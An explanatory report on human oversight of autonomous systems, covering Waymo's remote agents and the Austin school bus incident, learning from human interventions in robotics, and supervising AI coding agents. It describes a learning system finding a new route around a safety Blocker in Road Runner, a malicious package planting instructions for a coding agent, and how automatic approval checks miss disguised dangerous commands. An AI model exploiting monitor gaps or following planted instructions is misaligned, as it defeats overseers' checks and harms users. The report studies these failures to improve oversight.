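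The agent studies the scene on screen, then answers the question, chooses a lane or proposes a path. Waymo describes an agent guiding a car on a narrow, blocked street onto a private driveway, which the car would not normally use, to make room for a truck. The car checks each suggested path against what its sensors detect. In another of Waymo's examples, the car waited to follow a path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent then takes the next request from any car in the fleet. If the car still cannot continue, Waymo may send someone to drive it away.

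At Motional, another robotaxi developer, the car typically stops and sends a proposed plan, which the agent approves or replaces. May Mobility's agents also approve manoeuvres that go beyond the car's pre-approved behaviour. This design risks approval fatigue, in which an agent who sees mostly sensible plans starts approving them without much thought.

Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo's agents are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote drivers. Waymo insists that they only advise. For safety, what the agents are called matters less than whether the car can detect a wrong answer from them.

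### The wrong answer in Austin

In the Austin incident of January 12, 2026, described earlier, a Waymo car asked a remote agent in Michigan whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the Waymo was coming the other way on an undivided road, in clear daylight, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth went by before the agent replied. When the Waymo drove on, the car behind it followed.

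The car did much of what supporters of this arrangement want, but the human operator still gave the wrong answer. Lack of time does not explain the error. The car was stationary, so the operator did not have to answer within a few seconds, and waiting longer would mainly have held up traffic.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The agent may have had a poor view, taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus's signals were off, or selected the wrong reply. Each would need a different remedy.

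*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated pictures because of a slow connection. Neither explanation looks likely. The Waymo agents who need only a foreign licence work abroad, and this one was in Michigan. The median delay between a car and a US centre is about 0.15 seconds, far too short to keep the agent from seeing stop arms that were still out when the car drove past.

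The senator's report makes a stronger point when it questions why the car followed the advice, since all seven companies had said that their cars would ignore dangerous guidance. A car can check a suggested path because its sensors show whether a cyclist is in the way. An answer about what a scene means is harder to check, since the car may have requested help because its software could not interpret the scene with confidence.

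The software could still weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose it puts the chance that the bus is loading children at 90 per cent, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. After one "No", the chance is:

(0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.155

A car should not drive past a bus if there is a 16 per cent chance that the bus is loading children. If a second agent independently answered "No", the chance would fall to about 0.4 per cent. These figures are invented, and two agents who look at the same poor picture are not independent. A sensible rule would let one person's answer keep a car waiting but require a second opinion before the car becomes less cautious.

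The Austin case is one of many. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix in November 2025. The defect could make a car pass a bus after slowing or stopping for it, as happened on January 12. Better driving software alone will not solve the problem if remote agents wrongly cleared many of these cars to go, and better agents will not solve it if the cars never requested help. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

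Waymo could also have stopped operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, a safeguard that depended on neither the car nor the agent. The Austin school district had asked it to do so until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused, Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*.

### What the companies told the Senate

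The companies were fairly open about where their agents work and how quickly signals travel, though Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for delay.

| Company | Location of agents | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | Not given |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
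| Tesla | Austin; Palo Alto, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst |

About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines. The longer delay from there matters little for a stopped car that needs advice, though the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats it as a serious risk. The extra 100 milliseconds each way add a fifth of a second to an exchange that takes several seconds, most of which the agent probably spends looking at the scene and choosing an answer. Knowledge of the road rules where the cars drive is a better reason for concern, since agents abroad need a driving licence from the country where they work but not an American one.

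Working hours differ widely between companies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's agents do just under seven hours of active work and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's typically do seven and a half hours, with two 15-minute breaks and lunch. If agents make more mistakes late in a shift, Aurora is taking the largest risk, but the companies would need to compare error rates by hour to find out.

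Motional trains agents for about 60 days, including supervised work, and then judges them partly on how long they take to connect and resolve a request. Speed is useful when a car is blocking a road, but judging agents on it gives them a reason not to rewind the footage. Tesla and May Mobility also review whether agents handled requests well, and May Mobility turns poorly handled sessions into training simulations.

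All seven companies refused to say how often agents intervene. May Mobility argued in its letter that companies define this measure differently, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo considers the number of requests immaterial because its cars resolve most of them alone. Both objections have some merit, but a company could avoid them by publishing how many requests a person answered and what share of those answers changed what the car did. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. This suggests that its cars have learned to get around obstacles, but it does not show that the total number of requests has fallen.

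May Mobility also treated as confidential any incidents in which remote assistance played a role. Motional said remote assistance had played no role in any crash or near miss. When asked about such incidents, Aurora repeated that its specialists only give advice, but that advice could still be harmful.

### When a person drives from a distance

Remote driving depends much more on the connection, because the driver sees the road with a delay and each command takes time to reach the car. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 4 metres.

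Tesla permits remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and can then drive it at up to 16 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that an operator can quickly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at about 3 kilometres an hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

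Keeping speeds low limits the harm from remote driving but has not prevented crashes. *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* (Walford, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Tesla had formally classified a crash as a remote operator collision. According to *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026), the operator had driven a Model Y into a tree stump, causing little damage.

A later reading of NHTSA's crash reports, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025, including five in which a remote operator was driving. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took control. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox include no crash with a remote driver, but this would be expected because their staff advise the cars rather than drive them. The difference therefore does not show that Tesla's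 operators are unusually bad at driving. Judging that would require knowing how often and how far they drive.

Tesla reported that its automated system was engaged in all five crashes, but for two of them it did not list a remote operator under driver type. An analyst relying on that field would miss the remote operator's involvement in those two crashes and could attribute a person's mistakes to the software.

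### How many cars one person can help

Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress, a website about long-run improvements in living standards. Waymo has about one agent on duty for every 43 vehicles, which Human Progress takes as evidence that Waymo's cars handle the vast majority of situations alone.

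The ratio of agents to cars limits how much help the cars can get. If each agent helps one car at a time, no more than 70 of the 3,000 cars, or 2.3 per cent, can have an agent's attention at any moment. Requests could still be frequent. The fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, or about 38,000 kilometres an hour. If we assume that each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 an hour, or one for every 4.6 kilometres driven. This is a maximum, not an estimate of how often the cars ask.

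How many cars an agent can support depends on the share of time that agents are busy:

share of time busy = requests per hour × hours per request ÷ number of agents

Suppose each car asks twice an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. One agent could in principle serve 60 cars, but only if every request arrived just as the previous one ended. Real requests arrive unevenly, so some cars have to wait. The standard formulas for queues with randomly timed requests give these average waits:

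| Share of time agents are busy | One agent working alone | Ten agents sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | Under 1 second |
| 80% | 2 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 50 seconds |

Waits grow steeply as agents approach full use. Sharing a queue shortens them greatly, because even when all ten agents are busy, one of them soon becomes free. This is a good reason for Waymo to use a common pool. But each request then brings an agent a different car on an unfamiliar street, and the agent has to understand the scene from scratch. Assigning each agent a fixed group of cars would give them more context but make the cars wait longer.

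The formulas assume that one car's request does not make another's more likely. A power cut breaks that assumption. When San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day. The cars can treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo said the spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some responses, in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre. Hundreds of its cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

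A company with plenty of agents for normal demand can still leave cars waiting when many ask for help at once. Suppose 2,000 cars are on the road, each asks twice an hour, and 70 agents take 30 seconds per answer. About 33 agents are busy at any time, and hardly any car waits. Then the power fails in one city, and 500 cars stop at dark traffic signals and ask for confirmation at the same moment. The other 1,500 cars still need 25 agents. The remaining 45 agents can answer 90 requests a minute, so the last of the 500 cars waits more than five minutes.

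The backlog also persists, because a car that gets its answer soon reaches another dark signal. If the drive between signals takes three minutes, the 500 cars settle into a cycle of about 5.6 minutes, driving for three and standing still for the rest. To remove the wait, the company would need at least 71 agents for these cars alone. All the figures in this example are invented except the 70 agents. In practice the queue could be worse, because a waiting robotaxi may block others. Stanford CIS points out that a company may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its system treats each car separately.

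A larger fleet makes ordinary requests easier to pool, but requests from a power cut still arrive together. Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles. With 70 agents, that would be about 286 vehicles per agent. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling, which could justify more vehicles per agent on a normal day. The company should staff for the worst hour it is prepared to handle, or programme its cars to drop optional questions when the queue is long. Dropping them is reasonable at a traffic light that has lost power if the software handles four-way stops well, but it removes a human check just when conditions are unusual.

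Having enough staff for the busiest hour leaves many agents idle at other times. In the pilot experiment described earlier, participants' minds often wandered when they had nothing to do but monitor. An idle remote agent has the advantage that a request clearly signals when to pay attention, but the agent still has to start thinking quickly about a new scene.

### Failures that produce no question

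Some dangers arise too quickly for a remote person to help. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 27 kilometres an hour struck a nine-year-old girl, causing minor injuries, after she ran into the road between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says the car detected her immediately and braked to under 10 kilometres an hour before hitting her. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that a remote agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. An answer that takes several seconds could not have prevented the collision, and Waymo does not design its cars' requests for remote help as a way to avoid collisions.

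A car may also fail to detect its own mistake. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos from the petitioner, and the agency has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation. If the allegation is true and the software did not recognise the zones, the cars had no reason to request help with their speed, so extra agents would not have caught the error.

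In other cases, someone outside the car needs it to move. School Bus Fleet reports that an Austin police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. By the magazine's count, first responders have intervened in at least six similar incidents.

Asking for help therefore works well when the car can stop safely, has detected its own uncertainty and needs a judgement that people make reliably. A blocked street often meets these conditions. For sudden hazards, the car needs its own emergency braking. For errors the car does not detect, the company needs an independent check, such as a test driver during early deployment or a review of recorded drives chosen independently of the car's requests for help. The school bus cameras in Austin provided such a check from outside the company.

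One advantage of remote assistance over watching from the driver's seat is that a company can test its agents safely on the job. It can put a recorded scene with a known answer into the queue as though it came from a live car, and no vehicle moves if the agent gets it wrong. If each of Waymo's 70 agents on duty received one test scene an hour, the company would collect 1,680 results a day. At an error rate of 1 per cent, one day's results would measure the rate to within about half a percentage point. The scenes should include school buses with other cars driving past them. This test would cover only the agents' answers, so the company would still have to search its recordings for situations in which the car should have asked for help and did not.

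## Interventions that also train the system

A takeover leaves a record of what the system was about to do and what a person did instead. Engineers can train the system on that record, so one intervention can prevent an accident and also teach the system to avoid the next one. Many robots now learn this way. Training on interventions also makes an operator's mistakes more harmful, because the system may learn them too.

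### Why trial and error needs a brake

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The interview *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) discusses a car that learns from practice trips and is penalised for running someone over. The usual algorithms cannot predict the harm from an action unlike any they have tried, so the car learns nothing from the penalty until it has hit somebody.

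Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train a system without a single catastrophe, meaning an action that its human overseer considers unacceptable even at the start of training. Their method has three steps:

1. A person watches every action the system proposes. If an action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the system receives a penalty.
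2. A classifier called the Blocker trains on these decisions, learning to predict which actions the person would block.
3. Once the Blocker predicts well on examples held back from its training, the person leaves and the Blocker takes over permanently.

The researchers set the Blocker to act even on weak evidence of danger, because a needless block does less harm than a miss. They tested the method on three Atari video games. Two of the researchers watched for about four and a half hours with the game slowed down, and the Blocker then supervised for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

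| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | Deaths fell from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames |

Without oversight, the system caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalties without blocking reduced the number greatly, but the catastrophes never stopped. In Pong, they continued because the system forgot what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, further training sometimes raised its probability of choosing a catastrophic action to 0.3. A system may therefore need its catastrophic actions blocked for as long as it keeps learning.

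In Road Runner, a player can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the system found another way, running to the top right corner of the screen and waiting there for the Coyote, which chases it. Deaths rose almost to the level without oversight, probably because this behavior looked too different from the Blocker's training examples. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels cut deaths 20-fold.

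They estimated the cost of human oversight with a simple formula:

watching time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this gives 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about 4.4 hours. Once the system had learned to avoid most catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. If it had been this careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the estimate was at least a year.

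Even these estimates assume that the person never misses anything. In the Pong experiment, the system attempted a catastrophic action about every two minutes, roughly as often as signals appear in laboratory tests of vigilance. The more careful system would attempt one every 22 hours. People detect rare signals less reliably, so the labels would probably be less accurate as well as more expensive.

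The games were also easy to supervise because the person could avert every catastrophe at the last moment and needed no skill at the game. A driver, however, may have to act well before the danger is obvious.

### Learning from takeovers

A system can also learn by copying a person, which engineers call imitation learning. But small errors lead the system into situations the person never got into, where it has no examples to imitate and makes larger errors. Takeovers provide those examples because they begin where the system has gone wrong. Three methods published between 2018 and 2022 differ in who decides when a takeover should happen, and later systems have built on them.

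In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a human expert decides when to take over from the software driving a car. An earlier method, DAgger, switched control between them at random, which could make the controls feel slow to a human driver. With HG-DAgger, the expert takes over when the car seems unsafe, brings it back to safety and then returns control. The software trains only on what the expert does during these recoveries.

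The researchers tested HG-DAgger in a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles. The car trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. With simple copying, the car had one collision and left the road six times, and with DAgger it did each once. The researchers warn that these numbers are too small to be conclusive. They also write that the method is unsuitable where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly. In their experiment, one person taught the software using a second steering wheel while a safety driver watched the real car.

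In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot decides when to ask for help, either because a situation is unlike its training examples or because it estimates a low chance of completing the task. The user sets how often it may ask, such as in 1 per cent of time steps, and the software chooses its thresholds to match. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, the trained robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts on its own, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Part of the difference may come from extra teaching, because people supplied about 44 actions per successful training attempt with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger.

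Ten people then supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game between the robots' requests for help. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, compared with 5.1 when people had no card game but had to watch all three robots and decide when to help. People also reported less frustration and mental load when the robots asked. This supports designing machines to call for help, but an overconfident robot still won't ask.

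In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) shared 10 supervisors among 100 simulated robots. Their software sent help first to robots that were stuck, then to those most uncertain about what to do, then to those likely to get stuck. At the start of training, though, it left stuck robots idle so that supervisors could teach the others. The fleet achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of supervision as it did with rival methods.

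However, the supervisors in that simulation were algorithms. The method assumes that people have perfect awareness of every robot and can switch between them instantly. With four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small. This may be partly because people chose arbitrarily between equally good moves, which made the robots uncertain and led them to request help they did not need.

### What corrections add to today's robots

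Recent robots often run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence improves its models through practice. The robot makes some attempts alone and others while an expert watches and corrects it remotely. People then label each attempt as a success or failure. A second model learns from these labels to estimate how close the robot is to finishing. The software uses these estimates to mark each action as good or bad, except that it always marks human corrections as good.

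Practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Productivity at assembling boxes also doubled after two rounds of practice, each with 600 attempts by the system alone and 360 with human corrections.

These gains do not all come from the corrections. When the robots practised folding T-shirts and shorts without corrections, their output still rose by 50 per cent. In another test without corrections, a robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts. Amin and colleagues think corrections are useful mainly for fixing large mistakes. They write that interrupting a robot is disruptive and that even experts' corrections vary in quality.

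Copying people also limits a robot's speed. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports a method, with optional human corrections, that made the most delicate stages of four tasks up to three times faster. After 15 minutes of practice data, half of the robot's attempts at plugging in a network cable were faster than any human demonstration.

Another approach is to decide which parts of a correction to trust. *BEE* (2026) describes a system that estimates how consistently people correct each component of a movement. The robot stays close to the human example where corrections are consistent and has more freedom where they differ. The system averaged 91.2 per cent on three real tasks, compared with 57.5 and 42.1 per cent for two other methods, and needed the fewest interventions.

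Companies already train models on corrections from paying customers' sites. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes accounts from two such companies. At Weave, remote specialists step in when a laundry-folding robot gets a fold wrong. Adding Weave's data to the model's initial training halved the interventions per load. Ultra reports that one of its robots packed orders for a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy. If that is a share of time, a person had control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra uses the interventions to train its next model.

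Interventions could also fall because operators are paying less attention, but at Weave repeated failures to grasp a garment fell by 42 per cent over the same change. *EXPO-FT* (2026) describes interventions falling to zero as a robot learns its task, which is reassuring only if someone separately checks that the task succeeds.

In homes, a remote operator may do much more than correct the robot's mistakes. The Norwegian-American company 1X sells a humanoid robot called NEO for $20,000. An operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) notes that this raises privacy concerns. When the operator performs a whole chore, the robot gets a demonstration, but nobody learns whether it would have failed alone.

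Some researchers are now automating the intervention, as Saunders and colleagues did with the Blocker. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning system decides when to interrupt the robot, what to do and when to return control. A person still watches for the rarer failures that the second system misses.

### Stepping in early or late

With robots, as with test cars, an early takeover is safer but often hides whether the machine needed help. In an invented example, a warehouse robot veers towards a shelf 100 times, and each time it will hit the shelf in four seconds unless it corrects itself or an operator steps in. It corrects itself in 80 cases, 50 of them with more than two seconds left and the other 30 with between one and two seconds left. In the remaining 20, it needs a person. An operator who steps in with three seconds left prevents every collision. One who waits until two seconds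 are left is too late in one of those 20 cases, and one who waits until one second is left is too late in three.

| Time left at takeover | Takeovers | Needless takeovers | Self-corrections recorded | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 seconds | 50 | 30 | 50 | 1 |
| 1 second | 20 | 0 | 80 | 3 |

The early operator gives the robot plenty of examples of safe driving, but no evidence about which situations the robot can handle. The effect depends on how the software uses the takeovers. RLIF, a method summarised in *UniIntervene++*, treats the start of each intervention as a penalty. With the early operator, 80 of the robot's 100 penalties would be for situations it could have resolved, and the robot might become too cautious.

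Waiting to step in can be worthwhile if the robot moves slowly and the shelf holds pillows. If people walk past the shelf, the operator should step in early, and the engineers should look for the missing information in a simulator.

Late takeovers can also distort what the system learns. HG-DAgger records the software's uncertainty at each takeover and sets its danger threshold to the average over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, cars that started where uncertainty was above the threshold collided 12 times as often as those that started where it was below. But raising the threshold by a fairly small factor made dangerous places count as safe. If uncertainty grows as a car approaches danger, an operator who habitually reacts late will produce a threshold that is too high.

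### What a missed failure teaches

A Blocker treats every action the person allowed as safe, including those the person failed to notice. The harm depends on whether the misses follow a pattern.

Suppose an office robot makes 100 dangerous moves, 75 towards furniture and 25 towards glass doors, and its operator misses 16. If the misses are spread evenly, the operator has blocked 84 per cent of the moves of each kind. A Blocker trained on the operator's decisions will then stop all 100, including the 16 the operator missed, if it can tell furniture from glass and stops any move with more than a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous.

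Now suppose all 16 misses involve glass doors, because glass is hard to see on the operator's screen. The operator has blocked only 9 of those 25 moves, or 36 per cent, so the Blocker lets all 25 through. It stops 75 dangerous moves, while the operator stopped 84. A test against the operator's own labels would show only 9 misses, since it would count the other 16 as correct decisions. (These figures are also invented.)

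Lowering the Blocker's threshold to 30 per cent would protect the glass doors, but it would also stop more harmless moves. The greater danger is that the robot learns to exploit the Blocker's misses near the doors. If that route is quicker, the robot will take it more often, much as the system in Road Runner kept returning to the corner where the Blocker failed.

Other methods handle failures that the person misses differently. HG-DAgger trains only on what the person does while in control, so a missed failure adds no false example, but the robot learns nothing from it. RLIF gives no penalty if nobody intervenes. Physical Intelligence's practice method judges actions partly by the final result, so a missed mistake that ruins the laundry can still count against the robot, but a near miss that leaves the laundry neatly folded may not. Wrong corrections are a bigger weakness of this method,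 because the software marks every correction as good. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this is reasonable only if experts always correct well.

Sharing data across robots spreads these errors. AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* describes a fleet that pools data from the robots' own attempts and from human interventions, uses it to retrain one model, and sends that model back to every robot. One operator's blind spot could therefore affect robots that the operator never supervised.

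### How well the operators teach

These studies report detailed measurements of the robots but very few of the people overseeing them. Saunders and colleagues found that correcting labels made a large difference, but their overseers were two of the researchers, watching a slowed-down game. The ten people in the ThriftyDAgger study rated their workload and frustration over short sessions, which does not show how many failures they would miss in a full shift. Ultra says a better model means less fatigue for its remote staff but gives no measurement. The work can be monotonous. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who may spend eight hours a day steering a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee.

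Folding laundry would be a good task for testing whether operators miss more failures late in a shift, because a failure harms nobody. Professional operators would supervise robots for full shifts, and the researchers would occasionally make a robot do something wrong, such as dropping a garment, without telling the operators when. With about 370 of these deliberate failures in the first two hours of the shifts and as many in the last two, the researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10 to 17 per cent. They would need more failures if some operators are much better than others.

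A second team should then review the recordings without time pressure and correct the operators' labels. The researchers would train one copy of the robot on the original labels and another on the corrected ones, and compare how often each fails on new laundry. The difference would show how much the operators' mistakes raise the robot's failure rate, and whether the second review is worth paying for.

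## People supervising AI agents

An operator can see a robot drop a shirt, but a software agent may run hundreds of commands with no visible sign of a mistake. Most of the evidence about supervising these agents comes from coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, and browser agents, which look things up and fill in forms on websites.

### Four forms of supervision

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people set limits in advance, follow the agent's work as it happens or review the result afterwards. How closely they supervise depends on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they have. Many agents also stop to ask for permission or advice.

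| Form of supervision | Backup job | What starts a check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | On call | A prompt before the action | Too many prompts, most of them harmless |
| Watching live | Watching | The person's own suspicion | The agent may act faster than the person can read |
| Reviewing afterwards | Watching, with a delay | The end of the task | Some damage is already done |
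| Being called by the agent | On call | The agent's own uncertainty | No call about errors the agent does not detect |

Approving each action is formally an on-call job, but frequent prompts, most of them needless, turn it into something close to watching.

This form of supervision is becoming less common. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. On August 14, 2026, the default changed for new sessions on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that an automatic check now reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

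Many users had already stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.)

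Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruptions do not show how many failures these users catch. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who approve each action also have less need to interrupt, since they can refuse the next action. Users who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start.

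Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These frequencies do not show whether it asked at the right moments. Among other agents built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where errors are probably harder to spot.

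### What people miss at an approval prompt

In the largest test of approval prompts, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, it seeded a failure by replacing the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Anthropic reports that only 143 of them refused the command, a miss rate of 86 per cent.

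Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed, or 5 per cent. Adding a person to the check would therefore have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

People refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start. Approval fatigue probably explains some of the decline, but it cannot explain why about five in six people approved the dangerous command early on.

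The testers were not protecting their own files, so they may have been less careful than someone at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to change its default. Its data from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 per cent of the commands were safe. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or have more opinions about them.

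The developer and writer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to approve everything fails. But he points out that the automatic check still let through 11 per cent of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He describes an attack in which a malicious software package contains instructions for the agent to run an ordinary-looking command, which downloads a second package that steals data.

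Other tests suggest that automatic checks do much worse when the danger is hidden in this way. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) paired dangerous tasks with safe ones that used a corresponding command. When Claude Code used its own check on one set of tasks, 62.7 per cent of the dangerous ones ended in harm. The paper's alternative approver, which received a report of what each command did to the files, blocked the harmful command in 84.3 per cent of dangerous tasks and blocked only 1 per cent of the safe counterparts. Without the report, the same approver blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe counterparts. The 89 per cent in Anthropic's test therefore applies only to commands that look dangerous.

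People can do better when they expect trouble. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the results of a browser game played 40,000 times. The game was not a controlled experiment, and players presumably knew that some commands were threats. Some prompts also lacked the information needed to judge them. For example, reading a certain settings file exposes passwords only if the user stores them there.

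Approval rates can also rise when people review an agent's work after it has finished. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to software. Their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for the agent Copilot and 3.8 points for Devin. Among reviewers who worked with more than one agent, approval rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for three agents. These similar increases suggest that the reviewers changed, but the agents may all have improved over the same period.

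### Errors in work that looks finished

Many errors by agents are small faults in a result that seems complete, which makes them harder to spot than a dangerous command on the screen. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers notice these faults.

Each of 36 participants did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed a supplied test, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the test but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

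Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result and missed the other 43 (61 per cent). In 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One defect was in code that added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal it. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got with each of the 71 defects:

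| What participants did | Defects |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two in different ways. The largest loss came between the first two rows, when people checked the code but didn't test anything likely to reveal a fault. They mostly had trouble understanding what could go wrong, rather than staying active.

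The usual signs of attention are therefore a poor guide. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished people who fixed a defect from those who missed it. The time they spent did. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Success also rose with programming skill, from 17 per cent of silent defects fixed by beginners to 39 per cent by intermediate programmers and 57 per cent by advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company should therefore choose supervisors who know the work well, even if they have seldom used an agent.

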